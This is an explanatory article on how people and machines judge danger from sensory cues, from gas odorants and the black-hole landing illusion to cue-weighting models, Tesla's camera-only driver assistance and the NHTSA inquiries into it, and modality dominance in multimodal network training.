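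Smelling a gas leak also depends on the odorant arriving with the gas. NIOSH's *Odor Fade in Natural Gas and Propane* (2021), a safety advisory from the US institute for occupational safety, explains that soil, concrete and plasterboard can absorb or oxidise the odorant, mercaptan, while the gas passes through. New pipes and tanks also take it up on their inner walls. GTI's *Odorant Effectiveness* (2014) describes how rust in new steel pipes reacts with mercaptans to form disulphides, which smell less and stick more readily to the pipe. Operators compensate by adding extra odorant until the new pipe is saturated. In 2019, firefighters in Maine went into a newly renovated office building after a propane leak. The gas exploded, killing one of them and putting six others in hospital, and NIOSH identified odour fade as a key contributing factor.

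In February 2018, a natural gas explosion in a Dallas house injured all five occupants, one of them fatally. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traced it to a cracked gas main that an excavator had probably damaged in 1995. According to the NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Explosion* (2021), the gas seeped into the house through soil that removed its odorant. Gas had probably caused a fire or explosion at two other houses on the same block in the previous two days, but no resident of the three homes had smelled it. The company had added odorant as the regulations require. The NTSB concluded that methane detectors in the homes would have raised an alarm.

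A gas detector can only detect gas that reaches it. After a cement truck broke a gas main in Avondale, Louisiana, in 2024, people at the site could smell the gas and hear it hiss. A technician checked the ground and storm drains with a gas meter, found nothing and judged that there was no threat to life. The gas was travelling through the sewer, which nobody had tested yet. It reached a house about 100 metres away and exploded, killing one person. The NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas–Fueled Home Explosion* (2026) adds that the house had no gas supply, so its residents had less reason than most to own a gas alarm.

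US law still does not generally require natural gas alarms in homes, although the NTSB asked the federal housing department to look into gas detectors as early as 1976. According to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Alarms*, the agency recommended in 2025 that every state require them. The odorant added to gas may be part of the reason for the delay, since people can usually smell a leak and so an alarm looks unnecessary.

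Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell. Suppliers can't add an odorant to it because it forms when fuel burns in a faulty boiler or a generator, and the flame destroys any odorant in the fuel. According to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Basics*, from the US public health agency CDC, the symptoms include headache, dizziness and an upset stomach, which people often mistake for flu, and sleepers can die before they have any symptoms. Only an alarm near each sleeping area can warn people before someone is ill. More than 400 Americans a year die of accidental carbon monoxide poisoning not linked to fires.

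### Quiet cars

Car makers accidentally removed a cue to danger when they built cars that run on batteries. At low speed an electric car, or a hybrid running on its battery, is much quieter than a petrol car. *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* explains that the difference matters little above about 30 km/h, because tyre noise drowns out the engine. If pedestrians rely on hearing, the extra danger should appear in car parks, at junctions and on slow streets.

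Early crash studies suggested that hybrid and electric cars were more likely to hit pedestrians. *Incidence Rates of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles* (Wu, Austin and Chen, 2011) compared hybrids and conventional cars in crash records from 16 US states. Among the cars that had crashed, the odds that a pedestrian was involved were 35% higher for hybrids. *Pedestrian Safety on the Road to Net Zero* (Edwards, Moore and Higgins, 2024) found that electric and hybrid cars together hit pedestrians in Britain about twice as often per mile as petrol and diesel cars between 2013 and 2017.

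A later British study, Wadud's *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (2025), separated hybrids from electric cars and came to a different result. It analysed 167,092 pedestrian casualties from 2014 to 2023, of which hybrids caused 7,946 and electric cars 1,150. For 2019 to 2023, the rates were 57.8 casualties per billion miles for electric cars and 58.9 for conventional ones, as the University of Leeds' *EVs just as safe for pedestrians* reports. That difference is well within chance. The rate for hybrids was 120.1, according to Y94's *Electric vehicles are no more dangerous to pedestrian than gas cars* (2025), a radio station's summary of the research. This is probably because so many hybrids are city taxis, which spend the day among pedestrians and would have a high rate per mile even if they were loud.

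Quietness may still put pedestrians at risk even though electric and conventional cars have equal casualty rates. Electric cars are newer on average and more of them brake automatically for pedestrians, which would lower their rate and could hide an effect of quietness. Driving more in towns, if their owners do, would raise the rate. National casualty totals can't separate these influences or show whether a pedestrian stepped out because the street sounded empty. The totals are also a poor guide to the risk for blind pedestrians, who can't look for cars they don't hear.

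By the time of Wadud's later figures, regulators had begun requiring electric cars to make some noise. European rules have required new types of electric and hybrid car to emit a sound at up to about 20 km/h and in reverse since July 2019, and all new ones since July 2021. The US rule applies up to 30 km/h. Australia followed in late 2025, as The Driven notes. Y94 credits the sounds with a fall in the electric rate from 137.2 to 57.8 per billion miles. This probably overstates their effect, because many electric cars on the road after 2019 predated the requirement and the earlier rate came from a very small fleet. The rules are a sensible precaution, but the size of their benefit is uncertain.

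### Landing in a black hole

Pilots approaching a lit runway across water or empty desert on a clear night can experience the black-hole illusion. The runway is sharp and bright, but they see no other lights, horizon or ground texture. They feel too high, descend, and may hit the ground short of the runway.

Conrad Kraft, a psychologist at Boeing, reproduced the error with experienced pilots in a simulator and described the work in *A Psychological Contribution to Air Safety* (1978). He attributed the error to pilots keeping the visual angle of the lights constant. This is the angle between the near and far ends of the lit area as seen from the cockpit, and it should grow on a correct approach.

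An aircraft on a normal 3° descent path should be at 524 metres when it is 10 km from a runway 3 km long. From there, the runway spans about 0.69° of the pilot's view from its near end to its far end. If the pilot holds that angle constant, the aircraft follows an arc that sags below the proper path. At 5 km it is at 161 metres instead of 262, and at 2 km it is at 40 metres instead of 105. The pilot sees nothing wrong because the angle, the only thing the pilot is watching, does not change.

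Researchers disagree about whether pilots do this. Another explanation is that pilots compare the runway's outline with those of runways they know, so an unusually long or narrow runway looks like a normal one seen from higher up. Under either explanation, the cue causes no trouble by day, when pilots can correct it using other cues on the ground.

Airports deal with the problem by giving the pilot a direct measurement of the approach angle. Many runways have a row of four lights beside them. Each light looks red from below a certain angle and white from above it. Two red and two white lights mean the aircraft is on the right path, and four red lights mean it is far too low.

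### Which one will arrive first?

Road users have to judge when an approaching vehicle will reach them. In principle a single eye can do this without knowing the vehicle's size, distance or speed. An object of width S at distance D has an image of angle θ ≈ S/D. If it approaches at speed v, the image grows at the rate Sv/D². Dividing the first by the second gives

θ ÷ (rate of growth of θ) = D/v

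which is the time to arrival. Psychologists call this ratio tau.

People can misjudge which of two approaching objects will reach them first. DeLucia (1991), in *Pictorial and Motion-Based Information for Depth Perception*, showed observers simulated scenes in which a small near object and a large far one approached. The small one would have arrived first, but observers tended to judge that the large one would. They seem to have used image size, which is normally a fair guide to nearness, rather than relying on motion alone.

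Suppose a lorry 2.5 metres wide is 60 metres away and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide is 40 metres away, both approaching at 20 metres per second. The motorcycle will arrive in 2 seconds and the lorry in 3, but the lorry's image is wider (2.4° against 1.1°) and growing faster (0.8° per second against 0.6°). Of these measures, only the ratio of image width to growth rate gives the correct order of arrival. A driver waiting to pull out who judges by size or growth alone will mistake the lorry for the more immediate danger.

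In *Motorcycle Accident Risk Could Be Inflated by a Time to Arrival Illusion*, Horswill, Helman and colleagues (2005) showed people film of real traffic and found that they judged motorcycles to arrive later than cars. This may explain some crashes in which a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle, though in others the driver never noticed the motorcycle.

### Speed in fog

Two driving-simulator studies reached opposite conclusions about how fog affects perceived speed. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed Perception Fogs Up as Visibility Drops*, asked people to hold a set speed by eye. They drove faster as the scene became foggier, which suggests that fog made them feel slower than they were. This agreed with older laboratory work in which faint moving patterns looked slower than bold ones. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy Perception Slows Us Down*, found that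 drivers in fog overestimated their speed and slowed down.

The difference arose because the earlier study reduced contrast evenly across the picture, as a dirty windscreen would, whereas real fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than near ones. When visibility is 60 metres, the road surface 10 metres ahead keeps about 61% of its contrast and the surface 60 metres ahead keeps 5%.

Near and far parts of the road move through a driver's view at very different rates. If the driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the surface 10 metres ahead sweeps downwards at about 14° per second, while the surface 60 metres ahead moves at only 0.4° per second. Real fog hides the distant, slow-moving part of the scene and leaves the near, fast-moving part, so the average visible motion increases.

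Pretto and colleagues tested this explanation directly. When contrast was reduced evenly, their drivers sped up, as drivers had in 1998. Drivers also sped up in an artificial "anti-fog", which hid near objects more than distant ones. The two teams' findings about perception don't conflict, because they simulated different conditions, and the later team's simulated fog is closer to real fog. Fog can still be dangerous, since a driver who slows down a little may be unable to stop within the distance they can see.

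### How people weigh one cue against another

In daily life people usually have several cues at once. The standard account of how they combine them is a weighted average in which the more precise cue counts for more. Let two cues give readings a and b of the same quantity, with standard deviations σₐ and σ_b. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most likely true value s is the one that minimises

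(a − s)²/σₐ² + (b − s)²/σ_b²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = wₐa + w_b b, where wₐ = (1/σₐ²) ÷ (1/σₐ² + 1/σ_b²)

and w_b is 1 − wₐ. Each weight is proportional to the inverse of the cue's variance.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion*, had people judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. They first measured how precisely each person judged height by sight alone and by touch alone, and used those measurements to predict how much weight the person would give each sense when both were available. The predictions matched the results well. When the picture was clear, sight dominated, but as the experimenters added visual noise, the judgements shifted towards touch. People were also more precise with both senses than with either one alone.

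If the two cues have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the more precise cue reads 5 units too high and the other is correct, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 5 = 4 units too high. Under the same model, its standard deviation is about 0.9, lower than that of either cue. The person is therefore more confident than they would be using only the less precise cue, but further from the truth.

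The formula fails here because variance measures scatter, and a biased cue can be consistent. The runway lights in the black-hole approach are crisp, and a pilot who looked ten times would get much the same impression each time, so by the formula's standard they are an excellent cue. Only another source, such as an altimeter or an instructor, can reveal the bias.

The model's other main assumption is that both readings come from the same object. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the gap between two unbiased readings has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a gap of 5 or more should occur only about once in 40 times and suggests that something is wrong. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) had people locate flashes and beeps presented together. People merged the two when they were close and mostly treated them as separate events when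 they were far apart. The paper's model first estimates how likely a common cause is, then uses that to set how much to combine the readings. This protects against large conflicts, but a small bias of 2 units would look like ordinary noise and still leave the estimate off by 1.6.

Expectations can act as a further cue. *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) proposes that people expect things to move slowly and rely more on that expectation when contrast is low. As an invented example, suppose the expectation is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 metres per second, and the visual reading is 20 metres per second. If the reading has a standard deviation of 5, the combined estimate is 18.8. If low contrast doubles the reading's standard deviation to 10, the estimate drops to 16. This fits how drivers behaved when contrast was reduced evenly.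 It doesn't by itself predict the opposite result in realistic fog, where it matters which parts of the scene remain visible.

People also depart from the model in simpler ways. *Bayesian Integration of Visual and Auditory Signals for Spatial Localization* (Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin, 2003) found that adults gave sight more weight than its precision justified. In some tasks, children under about eight hardly combine their senses at all. *Young Children Do Not Integrate Visual and Haptic Form Information* (Gori, Del Viva and colleagues, 2008) found that touch dominated their judgments of size and sight dominated their judgments of orientation, even when the other sense was more precise.

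### How far the comparison with networks goes

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, compare learned systems with animals. They describe an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly, but this apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks similarly pick up any cue that earns the reward in training, whether or not the designers intended it.

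People and learned systems can rely on different cues. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When their answers matched one of the two cues, people chose shape about 96% of the time, while a standard image network of the period chose texture about 78% of the time. Both did well on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, so ordinary test scores did not reveal the difference.

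That gap has since narrowed. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their very large image model chose shape 87% of the time on the same kind of test, so the preference for texture depended on the model and its training. But Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine that scores as well as a person uses the same strategy, and a higher shape score doesn't remove that objection. All these comparisons set one visual cue against another within a single image, so they provide no direct evidence on how a network would weigh a camera against a lidar.

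## What have camera-only cars shown?

Tesla's camera-only cars on public roads are the largest trial of a machine that judges danger through one kind of sensor. Since 2021 Tesla has been moving its driver-assistance software to cameras alone, and about 3.2 million of its cars now have the most capable version, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, brakes and follows a route, but in the version sold to car owners, a person has to watch the road and take over when it fails. Nobody designed the trial as an experiment, and Tesla keeps much of the data confidential, so outsiders have learned less from these cars than their mileage would suggest.

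### How Tesla dropped radar

Teslas originally had eight cameras, a forward radar and several ultrasonic sensors, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. In May 2021 the company stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America. Tesla North's *Tesla Says Model 3/Y Deliveries From May 2021 No Longer Include Radar* (2021) quotes the company's notice that automatic steering would temporarily work only up to 75 mph and with a longer minimum following distance, and that emergency lane-departure avoidance might be off at delivery. The Model S and Model X kept their radar for about another year. Tesla said it changed the Model 3 and Model Y first because they sold in larger numbers and so would supply data faster.

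Tesla also stopped using radars it had already installed. Tesla's *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), a bulletin for technicians, covers Model S cars from 2021 and 2022. New software had switched these cars' Autopilot and active safety features to camera data, so Tesla considered the radar unnecessary and had technicians unplug it. The radar was a Continental ARS410, an older model than the height-measuring ARS548 described earlier. In late 2022, Tesla began removing the ultrasonic sensors as well.

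Former employees told *The Washington Post* that some engineers were aghast at the decision to remove radar and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, overruled them. They and other people the newspaper interviewed described a rise in crashes and near misses afterwards, as InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* reports. Many of these allegations are anonymous, and the reported rise is hard to assess without crash counts and mileage. Tesla says the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their active safety ratings in the US and Europe, and braked better for pedestrians than the versions with radar. That is real evidence, but such ratings come mostly from test tracks in clear air, where cameras work well.

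### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk gave two of his reasons for relying on cameras alone. He said vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks are the only route to a general solution.

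In theory, a noisy extra channel does no harm. Under the weighting formula in the previous section, a reading with ten times the other's standard deviation gets about 1% of the weight and still makes the combined estimate slightly more precise. If radar made Tesla's estimates worse, either the software gave it too much weight or its errors were systematic, like the ghost objects that crash barriers produce. Both are plausible in a real car. Electrek (2023), which spoke to Musk around the time of the change, later reported that he was mostly frustrated with the radars' quality and still believed a higher-definition one would help.

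The argument from human sight is right that a car needs cameras, because neither radar nor lidar can tell a red light from a green one. It also shows that driving by sight is possible. But people have fatal crashes in fog and glare too, and a carmaker that can fit a radar has no obvious reason to limit its cars to human performance.

By August 2025 Musk was claiming more broadly that radar and lidar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", Teslarati reports. He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said that combining cameras, radar and lidar was the right solution, but that this could prove wrong. If radar and lidar disagree with the cameras, Musk asked, "which one wins?" He added that this is why Waymo's driverless taxis can't use highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, and Waymo later opened highway rides to the public.

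We can use the likelihood ratios from the first section to decide which sensor to trust. Suppose, for example, that the odds of a stopped lorry ahead are 1 to 100 before either sensor reports.

- On a clear day, the camera shows an empty road, a reading 50 times as likely without a lorry as with one. An old radar reports something stationary, but a bridge would give much the same return, so this reading is only 3 times as likely with a lorry. The odds fall to about 1 to 1,700, and the car rightly drives on.
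- In thick fog, the camera image is grey whether or not there is a lorry, so its ratio is 1. The old radar leaves the odds at 3 to 100. A better radar that can tell lorries from bridges, with a ratio of 300, raises them to 3 to 1, and the car brakes.

Neither sensor has to override the other, but the calculation depends on the software detecting that the camera's reading has become meaningless. If the software treats the grey image as an empty road, even the better radar only raises the odds of an obstacle to 6 to 100, and the car drives into the lorry. Musk's objection therefore has some merit, because adding a radar may achieve little if the software can't detect that its camera has failed. A camera-only car needs the same ability so that it can warn its driver, and US regulators suspect that Teslas lack it.

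Leaving out lidar also saves money on every car. In 2019 Musk dismissed lidars as expensive and unnecessary.

### The investigation into poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and can order recalls. On 17 October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of an estimated 2.4 million cars after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

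On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that often comes before a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the number of cars to 3,203,754, partly because it adds two model years. It counts nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

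The alleged defect changed from a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility in the 2024 document to a failure of the degradation detection system in the 2026 one. That system is the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA does not allege that leaving out radar is itself a defect.

In the individual crashes it has reviewed, NHTSA has so far found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses then revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording seems to apply this last finding only to the later crashes, though news reports sometimes apply it to all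 nine. In the fatal crash, the car hit a pedestrian rather than a vehicle.

It is still only alleged that these failures amount to a defect across the fleet. NHTSA writes only that the available data "raise concerns" about the warning system, both as Tesla first released it and after a later update. Tesla began work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This implies that the update might not have prevented those three, and that the other six would probably have happened anyway.

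NHTSA has not said that radar would have prevented any of the nine. Radar might have helped, since sun glare doesn't affect it and its waves pass through fog and dust. But many older car radars discounted stationary objects, and the public documents don't give the speeds of the vehicles ahead, so a 2020 Tesla with its radar switched on might also have missed some of those vehicles.

### "Radar Saves Us"

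NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), mentions a document titled "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla had handed over earlier in the case. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, and asks for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments. The document is not public. Its title suggests that somebody at Tesla valued radar, but the document could be anything from a study of prevented crashes to one engineer's plea, and the title doesn't establish what Tesla's management knew or concluded.

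Several of NHTSA's other requests could produce better evidence than that document. The agency asks for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also wants any comparison of the system's performance across versions and configurations, and poor-visibility tests from before and after the switch to cameras alone. For two versions of the software that judges visibility, it requests the thresholds and the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

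In one request, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of misses. This request concerns the trade-off between misses and false alarms described in the first section.

Tesla also changed the warning in 2024, turning the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. Tesla may have had a good reason, since too many loud alarms can teach drivers to ignore them, but a silent yellow message is easy to miss. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. Its letter lists public statements that could have encouraged this misunderstanding, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a statement by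 Musk that it "can operate in all conditions".

At Tesla's request, NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of the answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", from 12 August to 23 September 2026 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The public may not see the answers even then. In 2025, Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, and no public version of it exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

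### Can better camera data solve the problem?

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is a change it calls direct photon counting. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation from glare, according to NHTSA's summary of the earlier evaluation.

The idea behind it is sound. A camera chip records roughly how much light reached each pixel, and a processor normally turns these raw counts into a picture that looks good to people, which can throw information away. Suppose a pixel can count up to 10,000 units of light and the processor shows everything above 8,000 as plain white. A lorry at 8,600 against a sky at 9,500 then disappears from the picture, but a network that receives the raw counts can still find it. In the first section's terms, Tesla has changed the reading, which can help where a larger network working from the same picture could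 not.

But if the sun is bright enough to push both pixels past 10,000, the raw counts are equal too. Light scattering inside a dirty windscreen or lens lowers the contrast before the chip measures anything, and so does fog or dust on the road ahead. Photon counting should therefore help with many cases of glare but much less with dense fog. No one outside Tesla knows how well it works in practice. NHTSA has asked for the test results, a list of the cars and software versions that use photon counting, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have made a difference in each crash.

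### The end of the braking inquiry

The public evidence about Tesla is stronger on false alarms. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars because some had braked for no apparent reason, often on sunny roads with shadows across them. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Over the inquiry, NHTSA counted reports about 25,900 cars, or 3.7% of the total, but no collisions.

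NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022, and new reports of unexpected braking had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 July, the same day as the letter about "Radar Saves Us".

The fall in complaints suggests that Tesla could make false braking rare without bringing radar back. Publicity drove some of the complaints, so waning attention may explain part of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of a drop from hundreds to three. However, NHTSA also writes that some of Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras only in mid-2021. Removing radar seems to have made false braking worse at first, which counts against the claim that radar was the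 main source of confusion.

The closure is weak evidence about how often the cars miss real hazards. A car can brake less often for shadows because its software has become better at recognising them, or because it now needs more evidence before it brakes for anything, which could make it miss more real hazards. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard to drivers was low, and added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

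### Why nine crashes give no rate

Dividing the nine crashes by the total distance driven gives a meaningless rate, because the crashes all happened in poor visibility and most of the driving did not. EVXL's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reports 3.6 billion miles on supervised FSD by April 2025, so that rate would be one crash per 400 million miles.

The crash rate should be based on the distance FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, which nobody outside Tesla knows. If that distance is 1% of FSD's total mileage, nine crashes come to one per 4 million miles. If it is 0.1% and the six incidents under review also count, the rate is one per 240,000 miles, about 17 times as high. Even if the distance were known, the rate would be uncertain, because chance alone could produce nine crashes when the true average is anywhere from about 4 to 17.

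The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate, ongoing audit of numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash.

Public crash reports contain little information, as a crash near Naples, Florida, shows. Early on 31 May 2026, a Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on a motorway, and three people died. The report became public in September. According to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*, Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on within the 30 seconds before the impact, but withheld the software version and the description of the crash. Readers can't tell whether the car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot,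 or whether its cameras had detected the lorry. The same article gives Electrek's count of 4,669 Tesla crash reports since 2019, 69 of them fatal, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Comparing Tesla with a fleet that uses several kinds of sensor is even harder. Waymo is the natural choice, but it runs driverless taxis in a limited number of cities, while Tesla owners use FSD wherever they like, including on rural motorways. A fair comparison would match road type, speed, weather and time of day. It would also need a single definition of a crash, because US rules require companies to report many minor crashes of driverless cars that they need not report for driver-assistance systems. Raw counts can therefore make the driverless fleet look worse than it is.

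Human supervision distorts the comparison in the other direction. A supervised Tesla crashes only when the software fails and the driver doesn't step in. Nine crashes would mean 900 dangerous misses if drivers catch 99 out of 100, but only 18 if they catch half. A Waymo has no driver to step in, so its crash count measures the system more directly.

Measuring the benefit of a second sensor also takes a lot of driving. If camera-only cars crashed once per 4 million miles in poor visibility and radar halved that rate, a study would need roughly 50 crashes without radar and 25 with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would have to drive about 200 million miles in poor visibility, or 20 billion miles in total if such conditions make up 1% of driving. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, when Tesla had driven none without supervision.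 At the assumed rates, a camera-only fleet would average less than one poor-visibility crash over Waymo's mileage, so a clean record in fog would have been almost no evidence that Waymo's lidars helped.

Even a large difference in a well-matched comparison would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two companies also differ in their software, maps and choice of routes. In 2021 Tesla had nearly identical cars on the road with and without radar, and it later switched off the radar in cars whose earlier records it already had. Comparing those cars' records by weather would be the best way to measure what difference radar made, at least with the radar and software of the time. Tesla publishes miles driven per collision for FSD, but gives no separate figure for poor visibility.

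### What other companies do

Waymo uses several kinds of sensor and presents their overlap as a safety feature. Its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones. The previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars, so Waymo too has been cutting sensors to save money, but it has kept every kind.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to many carmakers, takes a position between the two. For cars with an attentive driver who can catch the system's mistakes, it builds systems that rely mainly on cameras. For cars that let the driver look away, or have no driver, it adds radar and lidar as a second system that perceives the road independently of the cameras.

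Chinese companies disagree about whether to use lidar. XPeng began dropping it from new models in 2024 and promotes its system as vision-based, though the cars still have radar and ultrasonic sensors. BYD sells several versions of its driver assistance. The cheapest uses cameras, radar and ultrasound, and the more expensive ones add at least one lidar. Huawei, whose software runs in cars of several brands, still builds its more advanced systems around lidar. When Western commentators describe the Chinese approach as "vision-only", the term therefore usually means a car without lidar. Tesla's decision to drop radar as well is still unusual.

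These companies all have a product to defend, so their statements are better evidence of what they build than of what is safe. Much of the disagreement is about driving without supervision. There is far less dispute over whether a camera-based system can assist an attentive driver.

### Do the rules require particular sensors?

US vehicle rules do not require an automated car to have radar or lidar. From 2029, the federal rule on automatic emergency braking requires new cars to be able to stop for vehicles and pedestrians at set speeds. For pedestrians, they must do so both in daylight and in the dark. Carmakers can use any sensors that pass the tests. NHTSA runs these tests in clear weather, so a car could meet the standard and still fail in fog.

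NHTSA does not approve cars before sale either. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) explains that manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks afterwards. Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026) adds that even a fully autonomous car needs no permission from NHTSA if it has a steering wheel, brake pedal, mirrors and the other usual controls.

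Countries that follow United Nations vehicle regulations require approval before sale, but they also mostly regulate performance. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away. It sets a minimum distance at which the car must detect things ahead and requires the car to cope with conditions that reduce its detection range, for example by slowing down or handing back control. It also states that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazard. A maker would find that hard to demonstrate with cameras alone, although the regulation doesn't forbid camera-only systems. China's industry ministry took a similar approach in its 2025 draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, which relies on test scenarios and does not require lidar.

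The US rules are much more specific about equipment for human drivers. Standard 135 requires a foot control for the brakes, but the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi, has no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla certified the first few as meeting every applicable standard and put them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), and later demanded sworn answers about the missing controls.

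Press reports describe the regulator's questions about the Cybercab's pedals, mirrors, dashboard lights and turn signals, and about where and how fast it may drive. None of the reported questions is about radar, although Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* notes that the Cybercab drives on camera data alone. When glare or fog blinds the cameras in a supervised Tesla, the last resort is to warn the driver. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so it has to detect the problem and stop safely by itself.

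## Why does a network trained on several sensors come to lean on one?

A car with radar can end up in much the same position as a camera-only car if training gives the radar signal almost no influence on its decisions. This is called modality dominance. Another example is the kitchen robot that has a heat camera but recognises hot pans by their red trivet. The imbalance is unintended and usually comes from joint training, the standard method, in which one network learns from all its sensors at once.

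### How joint training works

Take a car with a lidar and a camera that has to report whether a pedestrian is ahead. Each channel has an encoder, a stack of layers that turns its readings into features. In a simple design, a final layer converts each encoder's features into a score and adds the two scores to get a total, s. The network's estimate of the probability of a pedestrian is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

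During training, software runs the network on a scene with a known answer and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a scene with a pedestrian is −ln p. The software then works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change with each weight in the network, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight in the camera encoder, the gradient is

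(p − 1) × (change in the camera's score per unit change in the weight)

Both encoders receive the same error, the factor p − 1. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) derive this for any number of classes and point out that the error is almost the only link between the two encoders' updates.

At the start, both scores are near 0, so p is 0.5 and the size of the error is 0.5. Suppose the lidar encoder learns quickly, because lidar measures distance directly, and soon gives pedestrians a score of 5. Then p is 0.993 and the error is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. The camera's gradient shrinks by the same factor, even though its encoder has hardly learned anything. If the camera encoder were training alone, its error would still be close to 0.5.

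The camera encoder still gets a strong training signal from scenes that the lidar gets wrong. If the lidar encoder recognises 95 of every 100 pedestrians in the training data, the camera encoder learns mostly from the other 5. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) describes this in terms of information: the loss falls almost to zero once the slower channel supplies what the faster one lacks, so the slower channel stays undertrained. This does no harm while the lidar works. When mud covers the lidar, the car needs a camera encoder that can also recognise the 95 pedestrians the lidar would have recognised.

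The 75-fold figure overstates the slowdown in the many real networks that train with Adam. This method divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a uniformly smaller gradient makes little difference. But Adam doesn't restore the balance between scenes, so the few that the lidar gets wrong would still dominate the camera's updates.

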